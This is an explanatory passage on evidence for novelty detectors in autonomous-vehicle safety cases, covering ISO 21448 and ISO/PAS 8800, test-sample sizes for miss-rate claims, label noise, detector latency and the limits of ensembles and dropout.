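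The regions also need different repairs. Engineers can fill a gap in the data by collecting more tunnel images. For the badly learned bend, they may need to change the network or its training. If they cannot repair a weakness, they can narrow the ODD to exclude the conditions where it occurs.

### The road-vehicle standards

ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to make the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small, partly by finding unknown hazards.

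This grid resembles the four cases at the start of the section, but "unknown" means something different from "novel". A scenario is unknown if the engineers have not identified it, and novel if it is unlike the training data. Engineers may know that snow is dangerous but have no snowy images in the training data. They may also have thousands of images of a junction without realising that its shadows confuse the controller. A novelty detector can help them find unknown scenarios by flagging unusual scenes during test drives, but it will not flag the junction.

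ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, adds guidance on unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors in learned components. A high detection rate for novel images is indirect evidence that a vehicle avoids such behaviour. A manufacturer would still need to show that detection reduces dangerous outputs or triggers a fallback that makes them harmless.

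### Evidence about the detector itself

The detector can also fail, so the safety case needs evidence about it. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that take "in-distribution" to mean "safe" and use a detector's accuracy to show how safely a system will operate. A component that works correctly 99% of the time can still lead to serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of dangerous scenes, a manufacturer must test it on at least 299 independent dangerous scenes, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses even one, the test needs more scenes. The claim covers only scenes like those in the test, so 299 examples of fog are not evidence about snow.

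Tests of a novelty detector should include novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, which are harder to detect than obviously different ones. For a safety-critical system, Hodge and colleagues consider missing few novel inputs more important than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They want independent testers to verify a model with data that its developers did not use for training.

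Errors in the training labels can also weaken a detector. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detection methods. The methods performed clearly worse when their classifiers had learned from unreliable labels, and many could not separate novel images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. The effects varied and were hard to predict, so engineers would have to test for them with their own data.

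Few studies report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest it could take. The Duckiebot collisions showed that an average is not enough, because a correct alarm may not prevent an accident if it arrives late.

Hodge and colleagues also judge ensembles and dropout, the usual ways of approximating uncertainty, insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation. They accept both methods for testing a model before release and for systems with low safety requirements. This judgment is stricter than the simulated driving results might suggest, but those results came from one simulator and one steering network design, and a safety case would require far more evidence.

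Evidence that novelty predicts failure has to be kept current, because a new road layout or a retrained controller can change which scenes are novel and which ones cause errors. Engineers may then have to retrain the detector and revise the safety case, including its description of the operational design domain.
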